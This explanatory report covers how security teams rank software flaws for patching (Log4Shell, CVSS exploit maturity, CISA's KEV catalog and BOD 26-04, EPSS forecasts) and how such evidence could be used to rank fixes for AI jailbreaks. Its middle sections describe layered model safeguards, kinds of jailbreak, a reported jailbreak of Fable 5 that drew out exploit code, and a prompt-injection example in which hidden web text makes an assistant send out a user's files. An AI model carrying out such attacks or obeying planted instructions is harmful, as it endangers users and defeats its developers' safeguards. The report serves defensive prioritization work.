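# Using Evidence of Real-World Exploitation to Prioritize AI Jailbreak Fixes

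## What problem do software patching and jailbreak repair have in common?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software should not allow. Vulnerability management is the work of finding these flaws in an organization's software and deciding what to do about each. Security teams learn of far more vulnerabilities than they can fix, so they rank them, and many teams move a flaw up the list when working attack code is public or attackers are already using the flaw. Developers of AI models now face a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. People keep finding new jailbreaks, each repair takes resources, and developers have no settled rule for which to repair first.

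### Log4Shell, from report to attack

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep a log, a record of their activity. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. In 2013 the project accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j look up data on other servers while writing a log entry, with no restriction on which servers. Anyone who could get a specially written line of text into a log could therefore make the program contact a server they chose, download code from it and run that code. This flaw became known as Log4Shell. Getting text into a log is often trivial. IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?* gives the example of an older version of Minecraft that logged players' messages, so an attacker only had to type the line into the public chat.

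The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) describes what followed in detail. On November 24, 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately emailed Apache a report that identified the faulty code and included a proof of concept. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is an exploit that only shows the vulnerability can be used. Apache also needed a CVE identifier, the public reference number for a disclosed software vulnerability. Apache reserved CVE-2021-44228 on November 26 and published it on December 10, according to the CVE Program's *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021).

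Apache had been working on the fix in a public code repository, and on December 9, before the fix was released, a Chinese security company posted a redacted screenshot of a proof of concept on the messaging service WeChat. Reports of attacks followed on Twitter. Apache moved its release up to December 10, but by then attackers were exploiting Log4Shell in the wild, meaning against real targets and not only in tests. One technology company saw a spike in scanning less than two hours after publication, and five days after disclosure the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploitation attempts per second.

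Defenders struggled to tell how many of those attempts were attacks, because security researchers were sending the same kind of probe to find vulnerable machines. Akamai, another network company, judged that about 57% of the exploitation activity it saw in the first week came from known malicious actors. A third company traced a high volume of the first attempts to security vendors and researchers. The company that observed the earliest exploitation on record, over two days from December 1, thought it looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's own proof of concept. Seven months later the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded, with some surprise, that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. It also found that there was no authoritative source on exploitation trends and that many organizations did not collect the information. So even for one of the most closely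 watched flaws in the history of software, people had to judge exploitation in the wild from incomplete evidence.

### More flaws than any team can fix

A team that learns of a vulnerability can remove it, usually by installing the vendor's fix, called a patch. It can instead make the flaw harder to exploit, or leave it alone because an attack seems unlikely or would do little damage. Gomstyn and Jonker, in *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*, call these options remediation, mitigation and acceptance. Every large organization accepts some vulnerabilities because the other two options take so much work. One US cabinet department told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, roughly what sixteen people work in a year. Efforts like this delayed other work, including the response to other vulnerabilities. Patches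 can also disrupt the systems they protect, so teams cannot simply install every patch as soon as it arrives.

The number of new CVE records more than doubled from about 47,800 in 2025 to about 109,000 in 2026 by December 5, based on the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the non-profit that manages several of the field's standards, had raised its 2026 forecast to only about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI tools. Some of the longer-run growth comes from changes in record-keeping. More organizations are now allowed to issue CVE identifiers, and the Linux project, which gained that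 right in 2024, went on to assign them to thousands of routine bug fixes.

Attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 vulnerabilities published that year, or about 1%. VulnCheck puts the share for 2026 at about 1.4%. A July 2024 study by FIRST and the Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, found exploitation activity for 13,807 vulnerabilities, about 6% of all those ever published, a result that Tenable's *EPSS shows strong performance in predicting exploits* reproduces. The share is under 1% when measured by the US government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities.

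These figures disagree mainly because they measure different things. A one-year tally misses flaws that attackers start exploiting later, which a cumulative tally includes. Network sensors pick up a single attempt anywhere, while a government catalog lists what officials have confirmed and consider worth acting on. The word "exploited" also covers very different amounts of activity. According to the Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of known exploited vulnerabilities don't turn up in more than 0.02% of organizations, and fewer than 5% reach more than one organization in ten.

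By any of these counts, if a team fixed a hundred published flaws chosen at random, probably more than ninety of them would be flaws that no attacker is known to have used. The share of flaws known to be exploited has held roughly steady as the total has grown, so the number of exploited flaws has grown too. Google's threat researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

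### Severity, likelihood and risk

Security teams traditionally sort the list by severity, meaning how much damage an exploit could do and how easily an attacker could carry it out. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. Log4Shell scored 10.0 because an attacker could exploit it without special privileges, elaborate preparation or a mistake by a user.

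Severity alone does not shorten the list much. Of the 17,223 vulnerabilities Epoch AI counted for November 2026, 7,995 were high or critical. Severity also leaves out likelihood, the chance that someone will exploit the flaw within a given period. The severity score includes ease of attack, but attackers may never bother with an easily exploited flaw in a product that hardly anyone runs. Risk combines severity and likelihood, and in its simplest form it is the likelihood of an attack multiplied by the loss the attack would cause. The loss depends on the organization, so the same flaw can be a serious risk to one company and a negligible one to another. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, therefore advise defenders to consider the likelihood of exploitation together with exposure (whether attackers can reach the vulnerable system) and "blast radius"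 (how far the damage could spread from it).

Suppose a company has time to fix one of two flaws this month. The numbers are invented.

| | CVSS severity | Chance of exploitation within 30 days | Loss if exploited (dollars) | Expected loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 9.8 (critical) | 0.1% | 5,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Flaw B | 6.1 (medium) | 40% | 200,000 | 80,000 |

A ranks first by severity, but B ranks first by likelihood and by expected loss, which is sixteen times higher for B than for A. If an attack through B would cost only 10,000 dollars, B's expected loss would fall to 4,000 dollars and A would rank first by expected loss, even though B would still be four hundred times as likely to be attacked. Evidence of exploitation therefore informs the decision but is not enough to settle it.

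Real attackers do target medium-severity flaws. In the first week of September 2026, decoy machines recorded attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix networking software with a severity score of 6.1, according to the Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation. Most of the other labeled flaws in that week's traffic scored 9.8. The Citrix flaw had had a CVE identifier since 2023, but a company that patched only high and critical flaws would have left it open.

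Log4Shell was easy to prioritize. It had the maximum severity score and attackers were plainly using it, so ranking by severity and ranking by exploitation both put it first. The choice of ranking matters when the two disagree, and the security industry has built many tools for those cases, including scores that take exploitation into account and catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities with deadlines for fixing them.

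### What a jailbreak gets past

Large language models answer requests written in ordinary language, and some users ask for help with crime. To prevent this, developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Many also run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers they classify as harmful. A classifier is separate from the model it guards, so it can still block a harmful answer after a user has talked the model out of refusing.

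Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this arrangement for one product, Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, and it relies on Fable 5's stronger safeguards to keep those abilities from the general public. When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead. Deciding what to block is difficult because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, which professional testers also do for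 a living. They are meant to allow benign work such as debugging. "Low-risk dual use" falls between these and includes finding vulnerabilities that other available models could find anyway. The classifiers deliberately block a large fraction of it, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. As a result, some honest users are refused, but a request has to look very clearly safe before Fable 5 answers it.

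With several layers in place, people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Within days of Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken its safety controls. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports Anthropic's reply that the method did not bypass the classifiers. OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026) reports that the researcher had bypassed only the refusals. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that interpretation, but the distinction is real, and any count of jailbreaks will depend on which layer an attacker has to defeat for a finding to qualify.

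Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, which was probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behavior and leaves the other safeguards in place. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks, so an attacker doesn't have to start again at each step of an attack. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most worrying kind and said at the end of June 2026 that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5. It also said that it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and that it expected many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. Like software vendors, AI developers will keep facing new flaws, most of which will not matter much.

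Jailbreak fixes, like software patches, have drawbacks. That June, researchers at Amazon reported a way to make Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the report, it placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Over the following two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's own tests had shown that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and the company cited no attack that had used it. Anthropic still gave the fix priority while the government waited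 for a response.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with prompt injection because both use crafted text to manipulate a model, but the attacker is different. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. In prompt injection, a third party hijacks the user's session by placing instructions in text the model reads. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarize a web page that contains hidden instructions to send the user's private files to a stranger. Log4Shell was somewhat similar to prompt injection, because the software followed instructions in text that it should only have recorded.

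An attacker can combine prompt injection and jailbreaking, for example by planting a jailbreak in the hidden text. But they pose different problems for deciding what to repair first, because prompt injection has a victim who may notice the loss and complain, much as a company notices that someone has broken into its servers. A user who jailbreaks a model has got what they wanted and has no reason to report it, and anyone the output later harms may never learn that a model was involved.

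### Which jailbreak first?

The two-flaw example applies fairly well to AI models. Suppose a developer receives two reports. One describes a universal jailbreak that a trusted researcher found after months of work and has shown to nobody else. The other describes a narrow jailbreak that is circulating on a public forum, where some people appear to be using it. The universal jailbreak ranks first by severity, but the narrow one may well rank first by likelihood of use. A software team with the same choice could consult a common severity score, a public catalog of exploited flaws and a daily forecast of exploitation. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI developers had "no agreed-upon standard for which findings to focus on most urgently", and shortly afterwards published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

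A jailbreak might need to be fixed sooner because it is public, or because people are using it to do harm. Whether either reason should count depends partly on how useful that kind of evidence has been to software teams, and also on whether anyone can obtain it. Dozens of companies saw Log4Shell attacks cross their networks but still could not say with confidence how many there had been. Use of a jailbreak against a hosted model shows up mainly in the records of the company that runs the model, as a conversation that its classifiers may have let through.

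## How do CVSS and the KEV catalog turn exploitation into a patch deadline?

A CVSS severity score doesn't include a patch deadline, so organizations set their own, and many base them on the score. *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) gives the example of a 14-day goal for critical flaws. US federal agencies must instead meet deadlines set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which depend partly on whether a flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. CVSS and the KEV catalog both use evidence of exploitation, but they differ in what they accept as evidence and in what happens when there is none.

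### Exploit maturity in CVSS

The CVSS score people usually quote is the base score. It covers properties of a flaw that stay the same over time, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage an exploit could do. Version 4.0 (FIRST, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, 2023) lets users refine the base score with the Exploit Maturity metric, which records whether anyone has attacked the flaw or published code for doing so.

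One example is a flaw that anyone can attack over a network without a login, special conditions or a mistake by a user. A successful attacker can read or change everything on the vulnerable system or shut it down, but cannot harm other systems. CVSS users write this as a vector, a string of abbreviated metric values: `CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`. The version 4.0 calculator places each vector in a group of similarly severe vectors and looks up the group's score. Changing only Exploit Maturity gives the following results for this flaw.

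| Exploit Maturity | What the team knows | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Someone has reported attacks, successful or not, or there are tools that make attacks easier | 9.3 | Critical |
| Proof-of-Concept | Exploit code is public, but the team knows of no attacks and no such tools | 8.9 | High |
| Unreported | The team knows of no public exploit code, attacks or tools | 8.1 | High |
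| Not Defined (the default) | The team has no reliable information either way | 9.3 | Critical |

Not Defined gives the same score as Attacked because FIRST chose to assume the worst. The base score therefore already assumes that attackers are using the flaw, and news of an attack can never raise the score above it. A company that uses only base scores will score this flaw 9.3 both before and after the first attack. The metric helps only companies that also fill it in for their other flaws, because those without reported attacks then drop down the list.

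Even then, a flaw under attack can rank below one with no reported attacks. The Citrix flaw, which decoy machines recorded attacks on in September 2026, had a severity score of 6.1. If that is its base score, attacks will not raise it, and the flaw will still rank below the example flaw, which has no reported attacks but scores 8.1.

The choice between Unreported and Not Defined depends on the team's sources as much as on the flaw. A team that has searched good sources and found nothing can reasonably enter Unreported. A team with poor sources may also enter Unreported because it missed the reports, and its score will then wrongly drop from 9.3 to 8.1. FIRST recommends using several sources of threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) and updating the metric as often as possible. In the first days of December 2021, somebody was already exploiting Log4Shell but no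 public report existed, so even a team with good sources would have had to choose Unreported under today's definitions.

The Attacked value also applies when nobody has reported an attack but a toolkit that simplifies attacks is available, even privately. FIRST reasons that easy-to-use code brings in attackers who lack the skill to write their own.

FIRST, the group that maintains CVSS, leaves this metric to the organizations that use the software. Vendors and public databases, including the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), typically supply only the base score. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding threat information. A company that doesn't add it gets the worst-case score for every flaw and no help in choosing between them.

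Exploitation counted for even less in version 3.1. Analysts rated it as high, functional, proof-of-concept or unproven (Hive Pro, 2023), and the formula multiplied the base score by 1, 0.97, 0.94 or 0.91 respectively, then rounded up to one decimal place. An equivalent flaw had a base score of 9.8. With the other adjustments left at their defaults, public proof-of-concept code brought it to 9.3 and unproven exploitation to 9.0, so it stayed critical whatever the evidence. Trend Micro's *What Is CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System)?* lists the limited influence of these metrics among the problems that led FIRST to write version 4.0. FIRST also dropped two related metrics, Remediation Level and Report Confidence (FIRST, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*), which left Exploit Maturity as the only threat metric. It can now change the rating of flaws near the boundary between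 high and critical. If a company gives itself 14 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days for high ones, marking the example flaw as Proof-of-Concept adds 16 days to the deadline.

### Getting into the KEV catalog

CISA started the catalog in November 2021 with *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that federal civilian agencies must follow. An earlier directive had set deadlines for high and critical flaws on internet-facing systems. *BOD 22-01* argued that this was not enough, because many critical flaws had never been exploited in the wild and attackers often chained together several lower-scoring flaws. By CISA's figures, attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities, but 42% of the exploited ones were used on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

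The directive gave agencies two weeks to fix each flaw in the catalog, or six months if its CVE identifier dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these deadlines in an emergency. It granted no waivers, so an agency that could not patch a system in time had to take it off the network. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that they faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

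CISA adds a flaw to the catalog when the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it in the wild, and there is a clear action for affected organizations to take. That action is usually to install the vendor's update, but it may be to stop using the product if the vendor no longer supports it. Because CISA requires a clear action, it can leave out a flaw even when it has good evidence of attacks, so the catalog is not a full record of exploitation.

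CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts an attack as exploitation even if it fails, for example because the target was not vulnerable or was a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attackers. The attacker must have been trying to exploit a system without its owner's permission. Scanning for vulnerable machines, security research and proofs of concept do not count. CISA accepts that publishing a proof of concept can make attacks more likely, but does not treat publication as a sign that they have happened or will happen. A flaw with public exploit code and no known attacks can therefore move from Unreported to Proof-of-Concept in CVSS without qualifying for the KEV catalog.

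CISA's criteria allow it to list a flaw after an attack on a decoy, so a listing is good evidence that somebody tried to use the flaw but weaker evidence that anyone lost data. Elsewhere CISA has described the catalog as flaws that attackers "used to compromise systems in the real world", which is a stronger claim than its criteria support.

Most of the evidence comes from security companies, researchers and other governments. CISA meets with whoever reports an attack to go over the evidence. It trusts an affected vendor's advisory, but when a news story or another company's press release reports exploitation, its analysts check the original source. If they don't consider the information completely accurate, they leave the flaw out and keep a private note in case better evidence appears. This probably keeps mistaken entries rare but also leaves out some flaws that attackers are using. CISA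 aims to update the catalog within 24 hours of having sufficient evidence.

CISA almost never removes a flaw from the KEV catalog. It does so only if the vendor's update causes a worse problem than the flaw itself, and it puts the flaw back once the vendor has corrected the update. CISA also adds old flaws without any sign of current attacks, because agencies may still be running old software. An entry therefore shows that someone has exploited the flaw, but not how recently.

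The KEV catalog held 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, 245 of them added that year, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). A public tracking page, *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), listed 1,590 on May 10, 2026. That increase of 106 in a little over four months is a pace of roughly 300 a year, faster than in 2025, but the catalog is still tiny compared with the roughly 109,000 new CVE records of 2026.

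Many organizations did not clear even this short list. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites Verizon's annual breach report, which found that organizations in general, not only federal agencies, had fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix a vulnerability completely had risen to 43 days. The deadlines also varied little between entries. Tod Beardsley, who ran CISA's vulnerability response section before joining the security company runZero, writes that most were two or three weeks, with an occasional deadline of one or three days that was "always a little mysterious". By June 10, 2026, CISA had given 31 entries a three-day deadline.

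### From one list to four questions

CISA already had a method for making finer distinctions, a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to an action instead of a score. One question asks whether exploitation is none, public proof of concept, or active. These answers correspond fairly closely to Unreported, Proof-of-Concept and Attacked in CVSS. SSVC keeps the answer on exploitation visible, while CVSS combines it with everything else into one number. From a score of 8.1 alone, an analyst cannot tell whether a flaw is very dangerous with no known attacks or less dangerous but under attack.

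On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced BOD 22-01 with BOD 26-04, which is based on SSVC. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA also revoked the older directive on internet-facing systems. *BOD 26-04* (2026) argues that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between a patch's release and the first attacks, and that agencies should concentrate on the most dangerous flaws and put off the rest. The deadline for each flaw now depends on the answers to four yes-or-no questions and not on CVSS scores.

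The first question is about the machine, and the other three are about the flaw.

- Can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to running the exploit?
- Does the exploit give total control of the software, or only partial control? Revealing everything stored on the system counts as total.

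The four questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers, and CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, publishes the table to help agencies apply the directive.

| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
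|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

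"Next system upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away. Forensic triage means checking whether someone has already broken into the machine.

Some published summaries get the three-day deadline wrong. In CERT/CC's table, a KEV flaw that gives an attacker total control gets 14 days if the machine is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated, but Tenable applies the three-day deadline to every KEV flaw that gives total control. Half of the KEV combinations in the table get 14 days, but runZero describes three days as the new benchmark for KEV flaws.

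A KEV listing brings the deadline forward in seven of the eight rows. In the remaining row the deadline is already three days, so a listing adds only the investigation. That row covers flaws like Log4Shell on a public server, which attackers can exploit automatically to take total control. CISA doesn't wait for evidence of attacks on these flaws, because the answers to the other questions already show that an attack is likely and would be damaging. A listing makes the most difference to flaws that look less alarming, such as the two kinds in the top rows, whose deadline changes from no fixed date to two weeks.

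The directive doesn't treat public exploit code as a separate factor. It reduces SSVC's three possible answers on exploitation to whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, and a proof of concept alone doesn't put it there. Public code could still influence CISA's judgment of whether attackers can automate the attack. But federal agencies treat a flaw with public code the same as one without until someone attacks, whereas CVSS distinguishes the two. The directive also doesn't use forecasts such as EPSS, which estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days.

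### One flaw, before and after listing

Suppose a vendor releases a fix for a software flaw on January 4, 2027. The flaw gives attackers total control, but they cannot reliably automate the attack. A federal agency runs the software on a public web server and on an internal machine that outsiders can't reach. No one has reported an attack. The public server has a 14-day deadline, which falls on January 18 if the agency counts from the release of the fix. The internal machine can wait for its next upgrade.

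On Friday, January 8, CISA confirms that someone has exploited the flaw and adds it to the catalog. The agency now has three days to patch the public server. Carpenter points out that these are calendar days, so the patch is due by Monday, January 11. The agency must also check the server for signs of a break-in. It has 14 days to patch the internal machine, which had no fixed deadline that morning. These deadlines apply even though nothing about the software or the agency has changed and the attack may have happened in another country.

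The investigation is needed because a patch keeps new attackers out but does not remove one who is already inside. The time limits in CISA's guidance run from the KEV listing. As Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarizes it, the agency should decide within two hours whether the rule applies. In the first day, it should save the contents of the machine's memory, which are lost when the power goes off, and only then install the patch. It should produce a written report within 72 hours.

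The deadlines can also get longer. If the agency takes the public server off the internet, the server moves to the second row of the table and the deadline becomes 14 days. An agency that cannot test a patch over a weekend can gain time this way, provided it can do without the public service. But it needs to know at all times which of its machines are exposed, and Beardsley expects arguments over what counts as exposed, such as a server behind a firewall when the firewall itself turns out to have a serious flaw.

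### Missing answers

Agencies have to work out exposure for themselves. CISA wrote that it publishes answers to the other three questions for every CVE identifier. But on the day the directive came out, Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* reported that only 45.8% of CVEs had CISA's SSVC data. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own version of the missing data, but anyone could check the figure against CISA's public records. For the remaining CVEs, agencies would have to judge automation and control themselves, though they could still look up any flaw's KEV status in the catalog.

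A flaw may be missing from the KEV catalog because nobody has attacked it, nobody noticed the attacks, CISA doubted the evidence, or there was no fix to recommend. The table treats all of these as a no, so a flaw gets a later deadline when information is lacking. CVSS does the opposite when it counts Not Defined as Attacked. Assuming the worst protects against attacks nobody has seen, but it makes every flaw look urgent. The KEV approach gives a team a list short enough to act on, but the team has to accept that some of the flaws it postpones are already under attack.

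FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for government use, has combined the two approaches (FedRAMP, 2026). Providers must assume that attackers can automate the exploitation of any flaw unless there is evidence that they can't. They must also evaluate whether each flaw is likely to be exploitable, and FedRAMP expects them to weigh many factors besides KEV status. Providers must meet the directive's deadlines for flaws in the catalog unless they have valid technical reasons not to.

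The new deadlines should be manageable. Tenable reports that in CISA's trial analysis at one large civilian agency, only 1% of vulnerability instances (an instance is one flaw on one machine) fell under a three-day deadline, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. However, the analysis covers only one agency, and a count of instances doesn't measure how hard each one is to fix. Agencies had to update their policies by August 7, 2026, and the deadlines in the table apply from December 7, so there are no results yet on whether agencies can meet them or whether meeting them prevents break-ins.

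### KEV status and the vulnerability database

A KEV listing now also affects how much public information a flaw receives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the NVD, the database many security teams and their tools use to get details of each CVE. For years NIST tried to "enrich" every record by adding a severity score, a list of affected products and other data. NIST (2026) announced in April that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In the first three months of 2026, they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. At that rate it could handle fewer than two in five of the CVE records published so far in 2026.

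Since April 15, 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of flaws, which AlgeriaTech lists as those in the KEV catalog, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in "critical software". The last category comes from a presidential order and covers products with powers such as control over a network. NIST aims to enrich KEV flaws within one business day. It still publishes every other CVE but labels it "lowest priority" and sets no date for enriching it, though users can request a particular record by email. NIST also moved its backlog, which had been building since early 2024, to "not scheduled". The backlog contained no KEV flaws because NIST had always dealt with those first.

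NIST also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the organization that issued the CVE identifier had already supplied one. That organization is often the vendor. Federal deadlines no longer depend on the score, but companies that still prioritize patches by CVSS score will more often rely on the vendor's assessment of its own product.

The product list may be the more serious loss. Security tools use it to find which of a company's machines have a flaw, so without it a team may not know it has a flaw to prioritize. NIST acknowledged that its criteria might miss some flaws with a high potential impact. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a less widely used product and CISA has not yet heard about it, the flaw can get a later deadline and a less complete record, which makes the affected machines harder to find while the attacks are going on.

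## How well do exploitation signals predict which flaws will be attacked?

CISA lists a flaw in the KEV catalog only after an attack, so a team that waits for the listing risks being among the first victims. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to rank flaws earlier. Every day, FIRST publishes a score between 0 and 1 for each published CVE, which is the estimated probability that sensors will detect exploitation of the flaw within the next 30 days. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* explains that each flaw also gets a percentile, which ranks its probability against those of other flaws. Most of the probabilities are very low, so a flaw can have a high percentile and still be unlikely to be attacked. The scores are free, and *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) reports that 111 security products included them by January 2025.

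### How EPSS makes its forecasts

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in detail for version 3 of the model. The researchers first recorded which flaws attackers tried to exploit on which days, using data from four organizations that run intrusion detection systems and honeypots around the world. These systems mostly compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns typical of an attack on a particular flaw. If any source reported a match, the researchers marked the flaw as exploited on that day, even if the attempt failed or the target did not have the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022 they collected 6.4 million of these records, covering 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all published flaws. To label a flaw for a given date, they checked whether it had any record in the following 30 days.

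They then described each flaw with 1,477 variables, called features. Some rarely change, such as the vendor, the type of programming mistake and the CVSS base metrics. Others can change from day to day, including the flaw's age, the number of references in its CVE record, mentions on Twitter and whether it is in the KEV catalog. Three features record whether exploit code is available from the public archive Exploit-DB, the code-sharing site GitHub, or Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks for security testers.

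The model is a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts flaws through a chain of tests on their features, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained the model on a year of data ending in October 2022, then used it to make a forecast for every flaw based on the information available on December 1. They compared the forecasts with the attacks the sensors recorded up to December 30.

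EPSS scores were also well calibrated, meaning that they closely matched how often flaws were attacked. With good calibration, about 10% of the flaws that score around 10% go on to be attacked. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none), was 0.0162, where zero is perfect. Low Brier scores are easy to get when attacks are rare. Sensors recorded activity against about 4% of flaws that month, so giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04, more than twice the EPSS score. Once trained, the model produces new scores each day from the latest features.

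Published exploit code contributed more to the scores than any other group of features, although the most influential single feature was the number of references in the CVE record. Public code therefore helps predict attacks, but it is weak evidence on its own. The researchers found public code for 24,133 flaws, about twice the number with a recorded attack. Even if every attacked flaw had public code, about half of the flaws with public code would have no recorded attack.

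The sensors limit how accurate the forecasts can be, because they cannot detect an attack that nobody has written a signature for. Most sensors sit where a company's network meets the internet, so they detect mass attacks on public servers far better than attacks on medical devices or cars. They also cannot distinguish criminals from researchers. Jacobs and colleagues believe that researchers cause only a small part of the activity, although researchers sent many of the early probes for Log4Shell. Version 4 of EPSS, released in March 2025, added data on malware and detections from individual computers. Even with these limits, EPSS can learn from years of daily attack records, and a forecast for jailbreaks would need similar records.

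### Coverage, efficiency and effort

Three numbers describe how well a rule for choosing flaws works over a given period.

- Coverage = exploited flaws selected ÷ all exploited flaws
- Efficiency = exploited flaws selected ÷ all flaws selected
- Effort = all flaws selected ÷ all flaws

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 50 of them in the next month. A team fixes 100 flaws, including 30 of those 50. Its coverage is 60%, its efficiency is 30% and its effort is 10%. If it had picked 100 flaws at random, it would have included five of the exploited ones on average, for a coverage of 10% and an efficiency of 5%. Random selection always has an expected coverage equal to its effort, which makes it a useful baseline.

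Jacobs and colleagues compared several rules on the attacks of December 2022.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the KEV catalog | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Has a Metasploit module | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| CVSS 9.1 or above | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS 0.36 or above | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| EPSS, with the cutoff lowered to match the CVSS rule's effort | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |

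More than half of the flaws in the KEV catalog showed activity that month, but the catalog was so short that it missed 94% of the flaws under attack. The Metasploit rule had better coverage and efficiency. A Metasploit module is tested, packaged code that an unskilled person can run, so it is probably a much stronger sign of attack than exploit code in general. The two EPSS rows show that lowering the cutoff catches more of the attacked flaws, but a smaller share of the work goes to flaws that anyone attacks.

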